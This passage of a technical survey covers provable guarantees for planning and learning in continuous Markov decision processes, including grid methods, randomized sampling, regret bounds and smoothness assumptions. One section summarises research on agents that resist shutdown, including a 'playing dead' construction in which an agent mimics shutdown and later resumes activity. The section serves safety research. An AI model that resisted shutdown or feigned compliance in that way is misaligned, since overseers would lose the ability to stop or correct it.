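The outcome also depends on how the value function treats environments that may end. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of one point and ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward and lets the environment continue with no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the tiny reward. With this definition, some ε-optimal versions of AIXI aren't even limit computable. If the value function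 counts every reward the agent receives, an ε-optimal version is limit computable. Leike and Hutter regard this as the minimum for an ideal meant to guide practical research, since an ordinary computer can then at least approach it. The guarantee is weak for anyone relying on the result, because the program's current choice of action may still be wrong and no one can compute in general when it will stop changing.

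## Proofs about approximate policies, and what each must assume

With discounted rewards and a known model, an algorithm can get as close to the best value as its user likes. The hardness proofs only limit how efficiently it can do so. Several families of algorithms have theorems guaranteeing such approximations, but the theorems need different assumptions. Some bound the error of a value estimate, and others bound the loss of a policy. None bounds the chance that the policy ends in a trap, which requires a separate kind of proof.

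### Grids

The simplest method replaces the continuum with a grid. On the vehicle's track, a planner could mark a point every ten centimetres, round each next position to the nearest mark, and solve the resulting finite MDP.

Suppose the true values have Lipschitz constant L, the marks lie δ apart, and the estimate is off by at most e anywhere. Rounding moves the next position by at most δ/2, which changes its value by at most L·δ/2, and the estimate at the mark adds an error of at most e. Discounting multiplies both by γ, so e ≤ γ(e + L·δ/2), and therefore

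e ≤ γ·L·δ / (2(1 − γ))

On level ground with a kerb and γ = 0.9, L is 10, so marks ten centimetres apart allow an error of up to 4.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With γ = 0.99, L rises to 100 and the top of the scale to 1,000, and the same marks allow an error of up to 495 points. Keeping the error to 1 percent of the scale takes about 450 marks in the first case and 4,950 in the second. A longer horizon makes the value function steeper and lets rounding errors add up over more steps.

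Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, treat a noisy version with one state coordinate and finitely many actions, under Lipschitz conditions like those in their lower bound. Their planner evaluates the costs and densities at the grid points and rescales the densities so that the probabilities sum to 1. They use a 1978 theorem by Whitt to bound the error by a constant times δ/(1 − γ). This bound has only one factor of 1/(1 − γ) because they also assume mixing, which keeps the value function fairly flat even over long horizons.

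Their algorithm solves the finite problem by repeated sweeps, each of which applies the Bellman equation once at every grid point. Every update averages over all the grid points, so halving the grid spacing δ makes a sweep take four times as much computation. The algorithm therefore starts on a coarse grid, sweeps until the remaining error is about as large as the error from the grid itself, and copies the result to a grid with half the spacing. Each level then only needs to halve the error. With γ = 0.99 and a mixing share ρ of 0.2, this takes about three sweeps, or a few more to make up for errors in copying. Without mixing it would take about 69. Sweeps on the coarser grids take so much less computation that all the levels together need only about a third more than the finest one, and the total matches the lower bound for this problem up to a constant factor.

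Mixing rules out the vehicle's cliff, since a vehicle at the bottom and one on the track never share a next state. Chow and Tsitsiklis report similar results without mixing and for more coordinates, but the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

### Acting on an inexact estimate

These theorems bound the error of the values, and an agent still has to turn the values into actions. The usual way is to act greedily, which means picking the action with the highest reward plus discounted estimated next value. If the estimate is within ε of the best value in every state, the greedy policy loses at most

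2γε / (1 − γ)

The lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* prove this bound and credit it to Singh and Yee (1994). The estimate can make the chosen action look better than it is by up to γε and the best action look worse by up to γε, so a single choice can lose up to 2γε in value. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, so the discounted losses add up to at most 2γε·(1 + γ + γ² + …). The notes state the theorem for finite MDPs, but the argument doesn't depend on the number of states, so it also works on a continuum, provided every state has a greedy action.

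With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 19.8. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100, so an estimation error of 0.1% of that range still allows a loss of almost 20% of it.

A small example reaches the bound. A vehicle in bay A can stay there for 0.302 points per step, or drive to bay B, which earns 0.5 points for the move and 0.5 in every later step. The best value is 50 in both bays. Suppose the estimate is 50.1 for A and 49.9 for B. Staying then looks worth 0.302 + 0.99·50.1 = 49.901, and moving looks worth 0.5 + 0.99·49.9 = 49.901. A greedy policy may break this tie by staying in every step, which loses 0.198 points each time, for a discounted total of 19.8.

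To use the bound, an engineer needs to know ε without knowing the true values. Chow and Tsitsiklis use the standard result that the latest estimate is off by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the last sweep. With γ = 0.99, a sweep that changes no value by more than 0.001 leaves an error of at most 0.099. On a continuum, the largest change must cover all states, including those nobody has checked, so the engineer again needs a Lipschitz constant. The greedy bound also applies to a neural network's estimate, but it needs the network's largest error over all states, and a small average error on test states is not enough.

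### Random states instead of a grid

Rust (1997), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, proposed replacing the grid with a random sample of states. The "curse of dimensionality" is Bellman's name for the exponential growth in cost as a problem gains coordinates. Averages over random points escape it, because their typical error shrinks like 1/√N for N points however many coordinates there are. Rust's algorithm uses such averages in the Bellman equation:

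1. Draw N states uniformly at random and keep them fixed.
2. For a given state and action, weight each sampled state by the density with which the action leads there. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Estimate the action's value as its reward plus γ times the weighted average of the sampled states' current values, and take the maximum over actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all the sampled states until their values settle.
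5. To get the value of any other state, apply the same formula to it once.

The last step avoids interpolating between the samples, which is subject to the curse of dimensionality even for random algorithms.

Rust assumes that the rewards and the transition density are Lipschitz in the current state, with constants that don't grow too fast with the number of coordinates d. He proves that the largest error over the state space is then at most ε on average over the random draws, using an amount of computation that grows like d⁴/ε⁴. Halving ε multiplies the computation by 16 for any d, compared with about 17 million for a deterministic grid with twelve state coordinates.

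The set of actions has to be finite. With a continuum of actions, even a one-step problem amounts to maximizing an arbitrary function, and Yudin and Nemirovsky showed in 1977 that randomization doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality from that problem.

The requirement on the density is a more serious restriction. Suppose each coordinate of the next state must fall in one half of its range, and the current state determines which half. The density is then 2 for each coordinate and 2^d for d coordinates. With 30 coordinates, a randomly drawn state has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being a possible next state. A sample of a million states will almost certainly contain none, which leaves the algorithm nothing to average. Rust described this "needle in the haystack" problem in a companion paper.

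*A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”* (Bray, 2022) proves how much the restriction excludes. Suppose Rust's algorithm can solve a family of problems with a sample that grows only polynomially in d, the number of state variables. Then that family can be approximated arbitrarily well by problems in which all but about log(d) of the variables behave like independent uniform noise. In the half-range example, with 1,000 coordinates and a density limit of d², the current state could influence at most 19 coordinates.

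The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each coordinate's distribution is from uniform. These divergences sum to at most the logarithm of the highest density. If the density is at most polynomial in d, this sum is at most of order log(d), so only about log(d) coordinates can have a divergence large enough to matter. Replacing any other coordinate with uniform noise changes the values by less than ε on average over states.

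Rust's theorem is therefore correct, but it covers few physical machines, because the next position and speed of a joint depend closely on the current ones. It fits economic models better if most of their variables are fresh shocks in each period. Bray also cites a 2021 study by Kristensen and co-authors, which found that the variance of Rust's method rises dramatically as state variables are added.

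Bray proves a second version of Rust's result under simpler assumptions. Its value estimates are accurate except in an arbitrarily small region. Bray sees no practical difference between a good estimate for all states and one for 99.9999 percent of them, but that is too optimistic if an agent acts on the estimate. The greedy bound depends on the largest error in any state, and an agent that picks the highest estimate may steer toward the few states whose values are much too high.

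### Planning for one state at a time

An agent only needs to choose an action for its current state, which it can do without computing values for the whole state space. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) plan this way in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, using a simulator that returns a reward and a random next state for any given state and action.

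The algorithm builds a tree by simulating each action C times from the current state, then from every resulting state, until the tree is H steps deep. It gives the last states a value of zero and computes values back to the root as in the tree for discounted POMDPs, but averages over the C samples of each action instead of over all possible outcomes. It then executes the best action at the root and builds a new tree from the next state.

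The algorithm only needs the average value of the next state. A few samples estimate that average well however many states there are, even though they describe the distribution of next states poorly. Kearns and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is within ε of the optimum in every state. Their proof requires finitely many actions and bounded rewards, but no smoothness, and C and H don't depend on the number of states.

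Building the tree takes on the order of (kC)^H simulated steps for k actions. With two actions, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value), the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give H = 79 and a C of about 55 billion, or around 10^870 steps. These are worst-case constants and smaller trees may work well, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Kearns and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, the number of steps must grow exponentially with the horizon. They left open whether it could be polynomial in 1/ε.

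Beck, Jentzen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations* that value estimates can be computed in time polynomial in 1/ε. The runtime still grows exponentially with the horizon, but the necessary horizon grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so the runtime grows as a power of 1/ε. Sparse sampling doesn't achieve polynomial runtime because it also needs more samples per action as ε shrinks.

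Their method writes the value after n Bellman updates as the value after the first update plus a correction for each further update. Early corrections are large but take little computation, so the method averages them over many simulated steps. Later corrections take much more computation, but they are so small that a few samples suffice. The theorem assumes a simulator, finitely many actions, bounded rewards, and a discount factor that stays bounded away from 1 as the number of coordinates grows. It does not assume smoothness, and extra coordinates only increase the computation needed for each simulated step.

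A polynomial amount of computation can still be impractically large here. For two actions and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires a sampling parameter of at least 1,600. If every reward is 1, so that the true value is 10, the method needs 21 levels to get within one point. The theorem's formula then gives about 10^73 simulated steps. Each further level multiplies the number of steps by about 3,200 and reduces the error by only a tenth, so the number of steps grows roughly as (1/ε)^77. With γ = 0.99, the same calculation gives an exponent above 1,200.

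The theorem bounds the root-mean-square error of the estimate at any one chosen state, so the error in a single run can exceed the bound. It doesn't directly bound a policy's loss, but by an argument like the one for greedy policies, an agent that recomputes the estimate with fresh random numbers in every state loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in expectation.

### Near-optimal and unsafe

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so no policy can earn a discounted total of more than 100. One policy earns the full reward forever. Another does the same, except that it first drives close to a cliff and has a 1 percent chance of falling, after which it earns nothing. This risk lowers its expected total by at most 0.01·100 = 1. Both policies are within 1 percent of the optimum, so proving that a policy is that close to optimal doesn't rule out the dangerous one.

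A risk repeated at every step can be worse. A policy with a 1-in-10,000 chance of falling per step has a value of about 99.02 in every state on the track, so it too is within one point of the optimum. Over 10,000 steps, its probability of falling is about 63 percent. Discounting also gives little weight to distant disasters. A plan to drive off the cliff after 459 steps loses less than one point, measured from the start, even though the fall is certain. The bound of 19.8 for greedy policies is weaker still, since it allows an almost one-in-five chance of an immediate fall.

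An exactly optimal policy isn't necessarily safe either. If driving along the edge earns more than one extra point in total, the optimal policy is to drive there despite the 1 percent risk.

Engineers can add a penalty for falling. With a penalty of 10,000 points, an immediate 1 percent risk of falling lowers the expected value by at least 100 points, so no policy within one point of the optimum takes that risk without a large reward. But the values now range from −10,000 to 100, so an error of one point is a much smaller fraction of the range than before. When the smoothness comes from noise, the Lipschitz bound also grows with the range, so a grid has to be about a hundred times finer along each coordinate. Discounting also still shrinks a penalty far in the future.

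### Bounding the probability of a disaster

Another approach is to bound the probability of the disaster. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* gives an algorithm that computes lower and upper bounds on the highest probability with which any policy reaches a given set of states, without discounting or a deadline. On the vehicle's track, that highest probability is 1, since some policy drives straight off the edge. It is more useful to bound the probability that one particular policy falls. The algorithm can do this too, because fixing the policy leaves a process without choices, which it also covers.

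The algorithm starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 for every state. It sets both to 1 at the bottom of the cliff, and both to 0 in a known set of states from which the vehicle can never fall, such as a locked garage. It then picks other states one at a time and replaces their bounds with the average bounds over the possible next states. A Lipschitz constant extends each result to nearby states, as it does for values. The true probability of falling always lies between the two bounds, so the engineer can stop at any time.

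The upper bound may never come down if the vehicle can stay out of both the garage and the ravine forever. If the vehicle stays parked outside both, its state never changes, so averaging leaves an upper bound of 1 unchanged, although the true probability of falling is zero. The theorem therefore assumes that every policy reaches the garage or the ravine with probability 1, which excludes a vehicle that can work indefinitely. Discounting would satisfy this assumption, because it is equivalent to ending the mission with probability 1 − γ in each step. With γ = 0.99, however, the bound would only cover a mission of about 100 steps on average.

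The algorithm also needs a known Lipschitz constant for the probabilities, and a cliff can easily violate this assumption. If the engineers know where the cliff is, they can divide the state space along the edge and extrapolate only within each part. Where the ground is flat, a smaller local constant gives tighter bounds. A prototype solved navigation problems with one and two coordinates in reasonable time. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm terminates with probability 1 but doesn't bound its running time. All the algorithm's bounds apply to the model, so an error in the wind model could make them false for the real vehicle.

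### Do guarantees survive small changes?

A model never matches the world exactly, so it matters whether a guarantee for one MDP carries over to a similar one. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study this for AI systems that might resist shutdown. They treat such resistance as the main sign of power-seeking, since a system that is off has no power. Shutdown is a set of states the agent can't leave, like a trap, except that the agent is meant to reach it.

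They use a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave. For each action, it adds the weighted difference in reward to the weighted Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions, and it takes the largest sum over all actions. The Wasserstein distance is itself computed using the bisimulation metric, so the definition is recursive and takes the whole future into account. Two MDPs are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

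The stability theorem assumes an MDP in which every policy within ε of the optimum shuts down after at most N steps on average. In any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum then shuts down after at most N + 1 steps on average. The theorem covers all such policies, so nobody needs to know which one the agent has learned. But it only transfers safety from one MDP to another, so someone must first establish that all near-optimal policies shut down in the original MDP. The cliff example shows that near-optimality alone doesn't guarantee this.

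The theorem also requires that no other state in the new MDP be too close to shutdown. Gunter and colleagues show why with an example they call "playing dead". They add a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which the agent can escape with a tiny probability δ in each step, and they redirect every transition that led to real shutdown into this state. If δ is 0.0001, the agent waits about 10,000 steps on average before becoming active again. The two MDPs can be arbitrarily close, yet no near-optimal policy in the new one ever reaches real shutdown. The change is small under the metric because an unlikely event barely affects discounted expected rewards, even if its consequences are large. A 1 percent risk of falling lowers the expected reward by only one point for much the same reason. Gunter and colleagues describe the behaviour as deceptive, although the agent in this construction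 has no way to reach real shutdown.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The permitted change may be extremely small. Adding a 1-in-N chance of shutdown to every step makes any MDP count as safe, because the agent then shuts down within N steps on average, whatever it does before that. An agent that eventually shuts down may also resist for a while first. For two MDPs with a thousand states each, the worst-case formula for computing the metric gives more than 10^16 operations per action. The proof covers only finite state spaces, though Gunter and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to continuous ones, for which suitable versions of the metric exist.

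A second theorem applies to one fixed policy that needn't be near-optimal, such as a language model whose inputs in use differ slightly from those in testing. It assumes that the policy's action probabilities change smoothly with the input, and bounds how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the MDP changes. The bound depends on λ, the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still possible. A value near 1 means the agent can stay among these states for a long time. With a single shutdown state and λ = 0.9, the probability falls by less than 110 times the size of the change, and with λ = 0.99 by less than 10,100 times. The bound holds only for changes below some threshold that the theorem doesn't specify. The measure of change multiplies shifts in the inputs by the number of states, so even a slight rewording may count as a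 large change for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible inputs.

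## Proofs about learning an unknown environment from samples

The guarantees so far assume a known model or a simulator. A learner with neither collects less reward than it could while it learns how the environment responds. We assume for now that the environment resets after every episode of H steps, so the learner's mistakes don't last. In the survey vehicle example, a crew winches the vehicle back onto the track after each run, whether or not it fell.

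Rewards are scaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. The regret after K episodes is the sum, over those episodes, of the best achievable value minus the value of the policy the learner used. A class of environments is learnable if a single algorithm's average regret per episode goes to zero in every environment in the class. *Projection by Convolution* (Maran, Metelli and colleagues, 2024) points out that one can get a policy from such an algorithm by stopping it after K episodes and picking one of its K policies at random. The expected loss of that policy is the average regret.

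### Why the class of all continuous MDPs is not learnable

Maran and colleagues show that no algorithm can learn every continuous MDP. In their example, each episode is a single step in which the learner picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for one number, a₀, and 0 for all others. Each failed attempt rules out only one of infinitely many numbers, so a learner that doesn't know a₀ in advance will almost certainly never find it, and its average regret stays at 1.

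A Lipschitz condition removes the problem. If the reward changes by at most 10 per unit, a reward of 1 at a₀ guarantees a reward of at least 0.5 anywhere within 0.05 of a₀. Ten attempts spaced 0.1 apart are enough to earn at least 0.5 once, and a finer search approximates the peak to any desired accuracy.

### The basic rate

The rate at which average regret falls depends mainly on d, the total number of state and action coordinates. We can derive this rate by dividing the state-action space into cubes of width δ and treating each cube as a single option. With all constants set to 1, the learner loses up to δ per episode, or up to Kδ over K episodes, because it can't tell the better points in a cube from the worse ones.

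The learner also loses reward while it finds out which cubes are good. After n visits to a cube, noise leaves an error of about 1/√n in its average, and over the n visits these errors add up to about √n. There are δ^(−d) cubes. If the K visits spread evenly over them, the total is about √(K·δ^(−d)), so

regret ≈ Kδ + √(K·δ^(−d))

Narrower cubes shrink one term and enlarge the other. The best compromise makes them equal, at δ = K^(−1/(d+2)), which gives a regret of order

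K^((d+1)/(d+2))

The average regret is therefore about K^(−1/(d+2)), and reducing it to 0.1 takes 10^(d+2) episodes. The vehicle has one state coordinate and one action coordinate, so d = 2 and learning takes 10⁴ episodes. For a machine with six state coordinates and two action coordinates, it takes 10¹⁰ episodes, or about 19,000 years at one episode per minute. An average regret of 0.1 still allows the vehicle to earn nothing in a thousand of its 10,000 episodes.

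No algorithm can improve on this exponent for Lipschitz MDPs in general, according to *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs* (Maran, Metelli and colleagues, 2024). Suppose the reward is the same everywhere except for one bump of height ε. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bump can be as narrow as about ε, so it could be in about ε^(−d) places. Telling the bump from noise takes about 1/ε² samples in each place, so finding it takes about ε^(−(d+2)) samples in total, which is again 10¹⁰ for d = 8 and ε = 0.1.

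Finite MDPs are much easier to learn, because their average regret falls like 1/√K. Reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes, compared with ten billion times as many for a Lipschitz MDP with d = 8.

### What a long horizon costs

The derivation treated each cube as if its reward arrived at once. When rewards arrive after many steps, the Lipschitz constant of the value function matters, and it can grow exponentially with the horizon. Maran and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid paying for this growth. Their proof hides a very steep function inside an MDP whose individual steps are all smooth:

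1. The learner's opening action sets its position for the next step.
2. That position and the next action determine a number f. The environment shrinks f by a factor of about L_p^(H−2), adds noise shrunk by the same factor, and uses the result as the new position.
3. Every later step multiplies the position by L_p, whatever the learner does.
4. The final position is the reward, and no other step pays anything.

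No step stretches distances by more than L_p, and the reward has Lipschitz constant 1. But the later steps undo the shrinking, so the learner receives f plus noise, up to a constant factor. Nothing prevents f from having a slope of order L_p^(H−2), and the learner must find its peak. The regret is therefore at least of order

L_p^(d(H−2)/(d+2)) · K^((d+1)/(d+2))

For a fixed average regret, this multiplies the number of episodes needed by L_p^(d(H−2)), because the cubes have to be narrower by a factor of L_p^(H−2) in each of d directions. With d = 2, H = 22 and L_p = 2, the number of episodes grows by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. With L_p = 1.1 the factor is only about 45, and with L_p = 1 it is 1. The factor is therefore very large only for systems that strongly amplify small differences over long episodes.

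This is consistent with several published regret bounds that grow only like H^(5/2), including the one for the algorithm of Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu. These bounds include the Lipschitz constant of the value function as a separate quantity, which may itself be exponential in H.

Long and colleagues rule out this growth by assuming that L_p is below 1. Their learner estimates where an action leads by averaging past transitions, with more weight on those from nearby states, and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It bases the bonus on how much the observed values vary, which is often much less than the full range of possible values used by earlier methods of this kind. Its regret grows more slowly with the horizon H than that of the other methods they compare. It grows like H^((d+3)/(d+2)), or H^1.1 for d = 8, compared with H³ for the earlier kernel-smoothing method of Domingues and co-authors.

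In exchange, the new method's regret bound can grow faster with K, because estimating a whole distribution of next states takes more data than estimating a single value. The exponent of K becomes (d + d_S)/(d + d_S + 1), where d_S is the number of state coordinates. This is still 3/4 for the vehicle, but it is 14/15 for the machine with six state coordinates, where an average regret of 0.1 therefore takes 10¹⁵ episodes instead of 10¹⁰. The bound may be pessimistic, because experiments by Domingues and co-authors suggest that, in practice, methods that learn a model can outperform methods with better bounds.

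### An optimistic learner, step by step

Most of these algorithms rely on optimism in the face of uncertainty, meaning that the learner acts on the most favourable assumption that fits its data. If the assumption is right, the learner earns a high reward, and if not, it learns something new. *PAC Optimal Exploration in Continuous Space Markov Decision Processes* (Pazis and Parr, 2013) applies this idea in C-PACE, an algorithm for discounted rewards and a single run without resets.

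Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. C-PACE assumes that Q is Lipschitz with a known constant L. It stores samples, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward r and the next state s′. Its estimate Q̃(s, a) is the average, over the k stored samples nearest to (s, a), of

min{ Q_max, r + γ·max over a′ of Q̃(s′, a′) + L·(distance from the sample to (s, a)) }

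Here Q_max is the highest possible value. The distance term raises the estimate by the most that a Lipschitz function could rise between the sample and (s, a). If fewer than k samples are close enough to be informative, each missing one counts as Q_max. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Take the action with the highest Q̃ in the current state.
2. Check whether the k-th nearest sample lies so close that L times its distance is at most a set tolerance. If so, the pair counts as known, and C-PACE stores nothing.
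3. Otherwise, store the new sample and solve the equations for Q̃ again. They always have exactly one solution.

Suppose the vehicle can choose among five moves, the track has a kerb, and k = 1. Every move starts with an estimate of 100. The vehicle stays put at four metres and earns 6 points. Since the untried moves there still have estimates of 100, the estimate for staying becomes 6 + 0.9·100 = 96. At 4.3 metres the estimate for staying is 99, and more than 40 centimetres from the four-metre mark it is still 100. The vehicle therefore tries a different move next, and it keeps trying new moves and places until the estimates of the untried ones no longer exceed what it can already earn.

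Pazis and Parr prove that, with high probability, C-PACE acts much worse than the best policy on only a limited number of steps. If C-PACE is unlikely to meet an unknown state-action pair soon, its estimates are accurate for the pairs it will probably visit, so it acts nearly optimally. Otherwise, it will probably gain a useful sample. No pairs remain unknown after about k samples in each small region of the state-action space, so the number of poor steps grows roughly in proportion to the number of regions, which is exponential in d.

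The theorem's constants are large. Suppose the vehicle may fall short by 10 points out of 100, with a 1-in-10,000 chance that the guarantee fails. Splitting the permitted error evenly among its sources gives 1,750 regions, a k of about 8.5 million and up to 9·10¹³ poor steps. The numbers are this large mostly because the theorem covers random transitions, which the vehicle on its windless track doesn't have.

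C-PACE also needs a Lipschitz constant that isn't too low, because an underestimate adds an error to the guarantee. An overestimate only slows it down. The theorem compares the learner with the best policy from its current state, so a learner whose vehicle is at the bottom of the cliff counts as optimal, since no policy could earn any reward there.

### Small cells only where they help

A uniform grid uses as many cells for bad actions as for good ones. Adaptive methods start with a few large cells and split a cell once it has been visited often enough that its width causes more error than sampling noise does. An optimistic learner soon stops choosing poor actions, so the cells around them stay large. *Provably adaptive reinforcement learning in metric spaces* (2020) gives the first regret bounds for multi-step problems to reflect the smaller number of cells.

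These bounds replace d with the zooming dimension d_z, so the exponent of the regret becomes (d_z + 1)/(d_z + 2). The zooming dimension is defined using the state-action pairs whose value is within β of the best action's value in the same state. The number of balls of radius proportional to β needed to cover these pairs grows like β^(−d_z) as β shrinks.

In the machine with six state and two action coordinates, suppose each state has one best action and the loss grows in proportion to the distance from it. The near-optimal pairs then form a thin layer with six dimensions, so d_z is 6 and the required number of episodes falls from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the layer is thicker, d_z is 7 and the number is 10⁹. The number can't fall below 10⁸ when the definition covers every state, because every state has a best action. Zooming therefore reduces the difficulty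 caused by the action coordinates but not by the state coordinates, which usually cause most of it.

In one-step problems, adaptive algorithms never refine the regions of clearly poor actions. *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that they may do so in problems with several steps, although the size of the near-optimal set still bounds the regret.

### Learning in one endless run

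Without resets or discounting, the natural goal is a high long-run average reward. *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner and Ryabko, 2013) gives an algorithm for this case with finitely many actions. It divides a one-dimensional state space into n intervals and pools the data from each. From all the MDPs that fit the pooled data, allowing for noise and for differences within an interval, it picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows the optimal policy for it. It recomputes the policy only when the number of times it has tried some action in some interval has doubled.

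Over T steps, learning the n-interval model adds about n√T to the regret, and ignoring the differences within an interval adds about T/n. With n = T^(1/4), both terms are about T^(3/4). With d_S state coordinates, the regret is of order T^((2d_S+1)/(2d_S+2)), so an average regret of 0.1 takes about 10⁴ steps with one coordinate and 10¹⁴ with six. Ortner and Ryabko prove a lower bound that grows only like √T, which leaves a wide gap below the upper bound. When the Lipschitz constant is unknown, their learner tries several candidate constants and keeps checking whether the best one so far still performs well, which raises the regret with one coordinate from T^(3/4) to T^(4/5).

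The theorem assumes that the best average reward is the same from every starting state, so it does not cover the example of the vehicle and the cliff. It also requires a bound on how much total reward an agent can lose by starting in a bad state, and the regret grows in proportion to that bound.

Kar and Singh add adaptive cells and continuous actions in *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces* (2024). They assume that under every fixed policy, the vehicle's position eventually stops depending on where it started. This is an even stronger guarantee that no mistake has a lasting effect. Their algorithm, ZoRL, has regret of order T^(1−1/D) with D = 2d_S + d_z + 3, while fixed cells give D = 2d_S + 2d_A + 2, where d_A is the number of action coordinates.

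For many machines, ZoRL's guarantee is no better than that of fixed cells, although Kar and Singh present it as a gain from adaptivity. With six state and two action coordinates, fixed cells give D = 18, while ZoRL's D is at least 21 because d_z is at least 6. By these formulas, ZoRL has the better guarantee only when d_z is below 2d_A − 1, which requires more than half as many action coordinates as state coordinates. ZoRL did outperform its competitors in Kar and Singh's simulations, so its bound may be loose.

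### What higher-order smoothness buys

A Lipschitz function can have a kink at every point of a fine grid, and a learner has to allow for them all. Many physical quantities vary more smoothly. A function is called smooth of order ν if it is ν times differentiable and its derivatives up to that order are Lipschitz, so order 0 is ordinary Lipschitz continuity.

Given a simulator that can start from any state and action, Maran and colleagues find an ε-optimal policy with a number of samples of order

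ε^(−2−d/(ν+1))

The method approximates the value function by a sum of sine and cosine waves. With waves up to frequency N, the approximation error is about N^(−(ν+1)), so an error of ε needs N = ε^(−1/(ν+1)). The sum has about N^d coefficients, and estimating each one takes about 1/ε² samples, so the total is about ε^(−(2 + d/(ν+1))) samples. This exponent is the best possible. For d = 8 and ε = 0.1, the total is 10¹⁰ with ν = 0 and 10⁴ with ν = 3.

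In the worst case, ordinary regression multiplies the approximation error by the square root of the number of coefficients, and for d = 8 and ν = 3 the product no longer shrinks as N grows. Maran and colleagues avoid this problem by shifting each query by a random amount, which makes the average answer a blurred version of the function. They choose the blur so that the blurred function is exactly a sum of the allowed waves.

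The assumption is stronger than it looks, because applying the Bellman equation to any smooth function must give another smooth function, and taking the best of several actions often creates a kink. For example, if an action a between −1 and 1 earns x·a at position x, the best action earns |x|, which has no derivative at zero. Random transitions can smooth out such kinks, but deterministic ones generally preserve them.

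A learner without a simulator can't choose where to sample, and it gains less from smoothness. Maran and colleagues give two algorithms that approximate values or transitions by polynomials. For d = 8, the more general one, Legendre-Eleanor, has a useful bound only if ν is at least 4, and even then an average regret of 0.1 takes about 10¹⁸ episodes. The other, Legendre-LSVI, needs ν to be at least 8. It also requires smooth transition probabilities, which again excludes deterministic machines, but its regret grows only like H^(3/2), so smooth noise removes the exponential dependence on the horizon H.

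A single polynomial for the whole space is a poor choice if the value function behaves differently in different places. Maran, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Local Linearity*, instead cut the space into small regions and fit a separate polynomial in each. Their algorithm, CINDERELLA, looks for the most optimistic set of polynomials that fits the data. Fitting the regions separately keeps the approximation error from growing with the number of regions, and the regret is of order

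K^((ν+1+2d) / (2(ν+1)+2d))

This exponent is below 1 for every d and ν, so the average regret goes to zero. The result assumes that applying the Bellman equation turns every bounded function, even a jagged one, into a smooth one, which is possible only with noise. Under this assumption, the regret is polynomial in H. Maran and colleagues argue that all classes known to be learnable with regret polynomial in H satisfy the assumption.

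The following figures are for d = 8 and an error of 0.1, with constants set to 1.

| Method | Assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform cells | Lipschitz | 10¹⁰ episodes |
| Kernel smoothing (Long and colleagues) | Lipschitz, L_p below 1, six state coordinates | 10¹⁵ episodes |
| Legendre-Eleanor | order 3 | no useful bound |
| CINDERELLA | order 3, smoothing noise | 10⁶ episodes |
| Sine and cosine waves | order 3, simulator | 10⁴ samples |

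CINDERELLA's bound contains the horizon H and the number of coefficients per region as constant factors. With H = 20 and 165 coefficients, including these factors raises the number of episodes from 10⁶ to about 10²⁷.

### Kernels, priors and the dimension of a hypothesis class

Learners can also assume that the rewards and transition probabilities belong to a particular set of functions. One common way to define such a set is with a kernel, a formula for how closely related a function's values at two points are. Kernel smoothing, by contrast, only weights data by distance. With the Matérn kernel, a larger value of the parameter m gives a smaller set of smoother functions.

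How quickly an agent can learn under this assumption is in dispute. Sattar Vakili and Julia Olkhovskaya published a regret bound of order K^((m+d)/(2m+d)), which for d = 8 and m = 4 would mean 10⁴ episodes. The best earlier bound gives no guarantee in this example. In *Local Linearity*, Maran and colleagues report that they could not verify Vakili and Olkhovskaya's proof and discuss a possible gap in it. In 2026, Long and colleagues still cited the rate as matching a known lower bound.

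Gaussian processes use kernels to express a prior over functions. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) studies a learner that, in each episode, draws a model at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that model. The paper gives bounds under which average regret goes to zero even when the state space is unbounded. These bounds are on Bayesian regret, the average over environments drawn from the learner's prior. Kosoy proposed this kind of bound in her reply to Cohen. A learner with low Bayesian regret can still do badly in an environment that is very unlikely under its prior.

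Other bounds apply to any set of hypotheses and depend on its eluder dimension. The learner measures an unknown function at a sequence of points. A point is informative if two functions in the set can nearly agree at all the earlier points and still differ by at least ε at this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is informative. If the vehicle's engineers know that the reward changes linearly with position, two well-separated measurements determine it everywhere, and the dimension is close to 2 however long the track is.

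Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy derived regret bounds of this type for model-based learning in 2014. The bounds grow with the square root of the product of the number of steps, the eluder dimension of the hypothesis class, and a second dimension that measures how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class. Kar and Singh report that He and co-authors obtained a similar result for average reward in 2023.

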